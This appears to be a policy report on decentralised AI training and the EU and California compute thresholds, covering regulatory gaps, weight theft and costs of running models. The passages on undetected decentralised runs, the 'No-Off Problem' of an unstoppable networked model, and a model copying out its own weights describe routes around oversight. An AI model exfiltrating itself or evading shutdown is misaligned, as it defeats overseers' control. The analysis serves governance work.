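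Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, enough for training runs 50 to 5,000 times larger if the runs also last longer. It says this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the current rate. But at 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. To keep growing after that, the networks would have to attract more investment than Bitcoin has.

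If decentralised runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, they would reach the Bitcoin ceiling of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2029. By then, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would use about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 50 times as much. A slowdown at the frontier would narrow this gap, but if decentralised runs grew only at their pace of the last two years, they would not reach the ceiling until 2031. Epoch AI thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. Even if they did, it expects that the quality lost to compression and infrequent exchanges would hold them back.

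## What follows for rules that track large computing clusters?

Training a leading model takes so many chips and so much electricity that few organisations can do it, and their data centres are easy to notice. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) estimates that the largest runs draw well above 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. Regulators therefore use training computation to decide which models need extra oversight. This measure is also practical because developers reserve their chips in advance and can estimate the computation before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

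### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold was unchanged as of 27 July 2026, the date of the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 51*.

A model above the threshold is still legal, but the company must assess and reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) tells companies to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. A company can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it must supply evidence, and safety measures don't qualify it for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below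 the threshold as subject to these requirements. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Besides the main training run, companies must count fine-tuning and the computation they spend generating private training data, including data they throw away. If they generate 100 samples and keep the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. If they merge or average several sets of weights, they must add up the computation used to produce each set. A company that trained copies of a model at ten sites with DiLoCo would therefore report the same total as if it had done all the work in one building.

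The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above it must publish a report with each new model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they prevent the theft of unreleased weights. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

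The table compares the two thresholds with training runs from earlier sections. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates, and those for the two V4 models cover only the main training stage.

| Model | Training computation | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with California's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | 1/320 | 1/3,200 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/21 | 1/210 |
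| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1/4 | 1/40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/3 | 1/30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 10²⁵ | about equal | 1/10 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 times | 1/5 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times | 5 times |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is almost exactly at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule C = 6PD puts its main training stage slightly below that, but for DeepSeek-V3 the rule gave a figure about 10% below DeepSeek's own, and the law also counts later training. V4-Flash is well below the threshold, though it scored within two points of Pro on graduate-level science questions.

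A fixed threshold becomes too low as companies use more computation every year, because it then covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. The threshold also becomes too high as algorithms improve, because a model can stay under it and still be more capable than the models lawmakers had in mind. At the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI estimated, 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 achieves what took about 27 times as much in 2023.

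Both laws allow for changes. The Commission has to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and California's Department of Technology has to review its definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could check if a developer is covered. The California Legislature also wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose serious risks in future and need further legislation.

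### Does distributed training weaken these rules?

Both laws rely on developers to count the computation and report the result. Visible clusters help regulators notice a large run that nobody reported. Outsiders can estimate a run's computation from the hardware or from the size of the model and its training data. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines both methods and the difficulty of verifying declared and undeclared training runs.

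Kryś and colleagues argue that policymakers often confuse multi-site training with decentralised training. When one company links its own data centres, regulators still have a single owner to deal with. Kryś and colleagues expect multi-site training to strengthen the leading companies, because it lets them work around electricity shortages. A network of volunteers with nobody in charge would be harder to oversee. Kryś and colleagues also worry that training methods that communicate rarely could make undeclared runs harder to notice. They want better checks on who rents large amounts of computing power, and say work on these is moving too slowly.

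Kryś and colleagues think that export controls on chips will stay useful, because training with less communication still takes at least as many chips, and the largest companies can adopt any technique that decentralised projects invent. They suggest that governments also look at memory speed and the networking equipment that joins chips within a server. They see benefits in decentralised training too, such as learning from private data that its owners won't hand over to a company. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay far behind the frontier and society develops good defences.

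The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz are less worried. In Transformer's article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they said that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the computation for a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, cloud companies know which customers rent a lot of computing power, and linking large sites takes conspicuous construction work. This argument is good for multi-site training, but it doesn't cover volunteers on ordinary connections. In their case, reassurance has to come from the difficulty of the training. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said in the same article that training a frontier model that way is almost impossible.

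Reinforcement learning may change this, because it needs less communication between machines. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 showed that scattered machines can do much of this training, though it started from a finished model. Regulators who monitored only pretraining would miss any ability a model gained afterwards. Erdil stressed that nobody understands this newer use of reinforcement learning very well yet.

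Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised training runs to catch up with the frontier this decade, but it thinks they limit which models regulators can reach if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres. Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, it estimates that a decentralised run could reach 2 × 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, respectively. That is between 2 and 300 times the EU's threshold, and between a fifth and 30 times California's. So regulators could still find the very largest runs by watching data centres, but might miss some runs above a fixed threshold.

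Decentralised projects could reach the EU's threshold fairly soon. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much computation to reach it. At the 20-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured up to 2025, a decentralised run would reach the threshold in early 2027, and at the slower pace since then, in early 2028. Getting enough chips may take longer. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, roughly 1/200 of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. So far, each of the largest projects has had a company behind it that regulators could contact.

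### Shared ownership and the missing off switch

Alexander Long of Pluralis argues that decentralised training would make AI safer. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), he proposes that people who contribute computing power should own shares in a model that nobody can extract from the network.

He expects this to reduce the pressure to race. Companies cut corners on safety because they fear their rivals will get ahead, but if a shared network had more computing power than any company, companies would gain more by joining it than by competing with it. Smaller countries could own part of a leading model instead of depending on foreign ones. Users would know what data the model had learned from. Unlike with open-weight models, nobody could take a copy and remove its safeguards, because any change would need the agreement of the network's members.

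Most of this depends on the network being larger than any company's clusters. Long bases that claim on Bitcoin's electricity use. Epoch AI instead uses the money invested in Bitcoin, and estimates that a network could do a training run as large as the largest ones of late 2025. But it expects companies to be doing larger runs before any network gets that far. If the networks stay behind, the companies will keep racing. Publishing the training data also doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, because a network open to strangers has to defend against members who try to change the model's behaviour. Long lists this defence among the unsolved problems.

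He calls the "No-Off Problem" the core risk of his proposal. A company can cut the power to its servers, but a model spread over a network keeps running as long as enough machines to hold it stay online. If the model earns money, its owners have a reason to keep it running and newcomers have a reason to join. Stopping it would require all the participants to withdraw within a short time.

Outsiders might be able to ruin a dangerous training run by joining it and deliberately contributing bad work. Long points out that this becomes impossible if the network gets good at checking contributions, which it needs to do anyway to keep out saboteurs and cheats. The only remaining option might then be to physically disrupt the communication lines. He still thinks the proposal lowers risk overall, but he doesn't explain how its benefits would outweigh the risk of a system that nobody can stop.

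No existing project has gone this far. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training network was fully decentralised. Pluralis could have ended its 2026 run by switching off its own machines, which held the first and last stages of the model. Covenant-72B's participants relied on Cloudflare for storage.

### Running a copy takes far less than training

Limits on training restrict who can make a model, but not who can run it. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips for nearly two months, but three of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips can hold the finished model. A copy of the model would have to write about 44 trillion tokens to use as much computation as the training did.

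Anyone can download an open-weight model, and thieves might steal a closed one. The European Commission treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident that companies must report, even if the model itself copied them out. California requires developers to report a theft within 15 days, but only if it leads to death or injury. These reporting rules don't help once a copy is in circulation.

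Hardware still limits what someone can do with a copy of a model's weights. Three Blackwell Ultras would have room for about 20 long conversations with DeepSeek-V3 at once, compared with about 2,200 for a full rack. Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model's weights doesn't spread its abilities on a large scale, because serving many users still takes specialised chips, usually in clusters that most people can't afford. Governments can intervene with those clusters even when they can't recall the weights.

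Home computers are a poor substitute for such a cluster. If 28 people with gaming cards shared DeepSeek-V3, the delays on their connections would limit a single conversation to about 0.7 tokens a second, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about four hours. Smaller models run faster, and Petals reached six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, according to Long. Delay matters less when nobody is waiting for the answer. But getting quick answers from a large copied model would take several chips with plenty of memory in one place, which is expensive for an individual but affordable for many companies and universities.

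The barrier gets lower as smaller models improve. Qwen3.8 27B fits on one gaming card, so it needs no network, and Axel Labs ran the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one card with about 500 GB of main memory. Neither matches the leading models, but once a developer releases the weights of a model that runs on one card, people can run it without a cluster that regulators could track.

### If one gaming PC is enough

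Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that if a human-level system can run on a single gaming PC, monitoring and regulation are much less likely to keep people from building dangerous versions. He expects the technology to be "abundant and ungovernable" in that case, unless governments resort to totalitarian levels of surveillance.

Rules on training might not help either. By Byrnes's figures, a machine that learned as efficiently as a child would need about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold. If training takes several hundred million times as much computation as a year of use, as Karnofsky estimated for AI, the total is around 10³⁰ FLOP, far above both thresholds. Byrnes doubts the difference matters much in practice, because he expects someone to leak the weights of such a model sooner or later. He thinks adapting a leaked model is about as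 risky as training a new one and needs much less computation.

One objection is that large companies would have smarter systems than anyone with a gaming PC, and could use them to protect everyone else. Byrnes thinks they may not try, or may fail. Similarly, he says, governments have plenty of power and employ many clever people, but they haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. He thinks a system as able as a great scientist could plan a pandemic even if smarter systems existed elsewhere.

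Byrnes's argument depends on an algorithm that nobody has invented. Today's single-card models are far behind the leaders, and as long as progress comes mostly from larger training runs, regulators can anticipate the most capable models. Byrnes thinks a start-up or a university group might find the new algorithm, since people run far more experiments on small clusters than on the largest ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and others have argued that developing human-level AI sooner would be safer, because fewer chips would be available to run it. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that, since 130,000 RTX 4090s had reportedly been sold when he wrote in early 2023.
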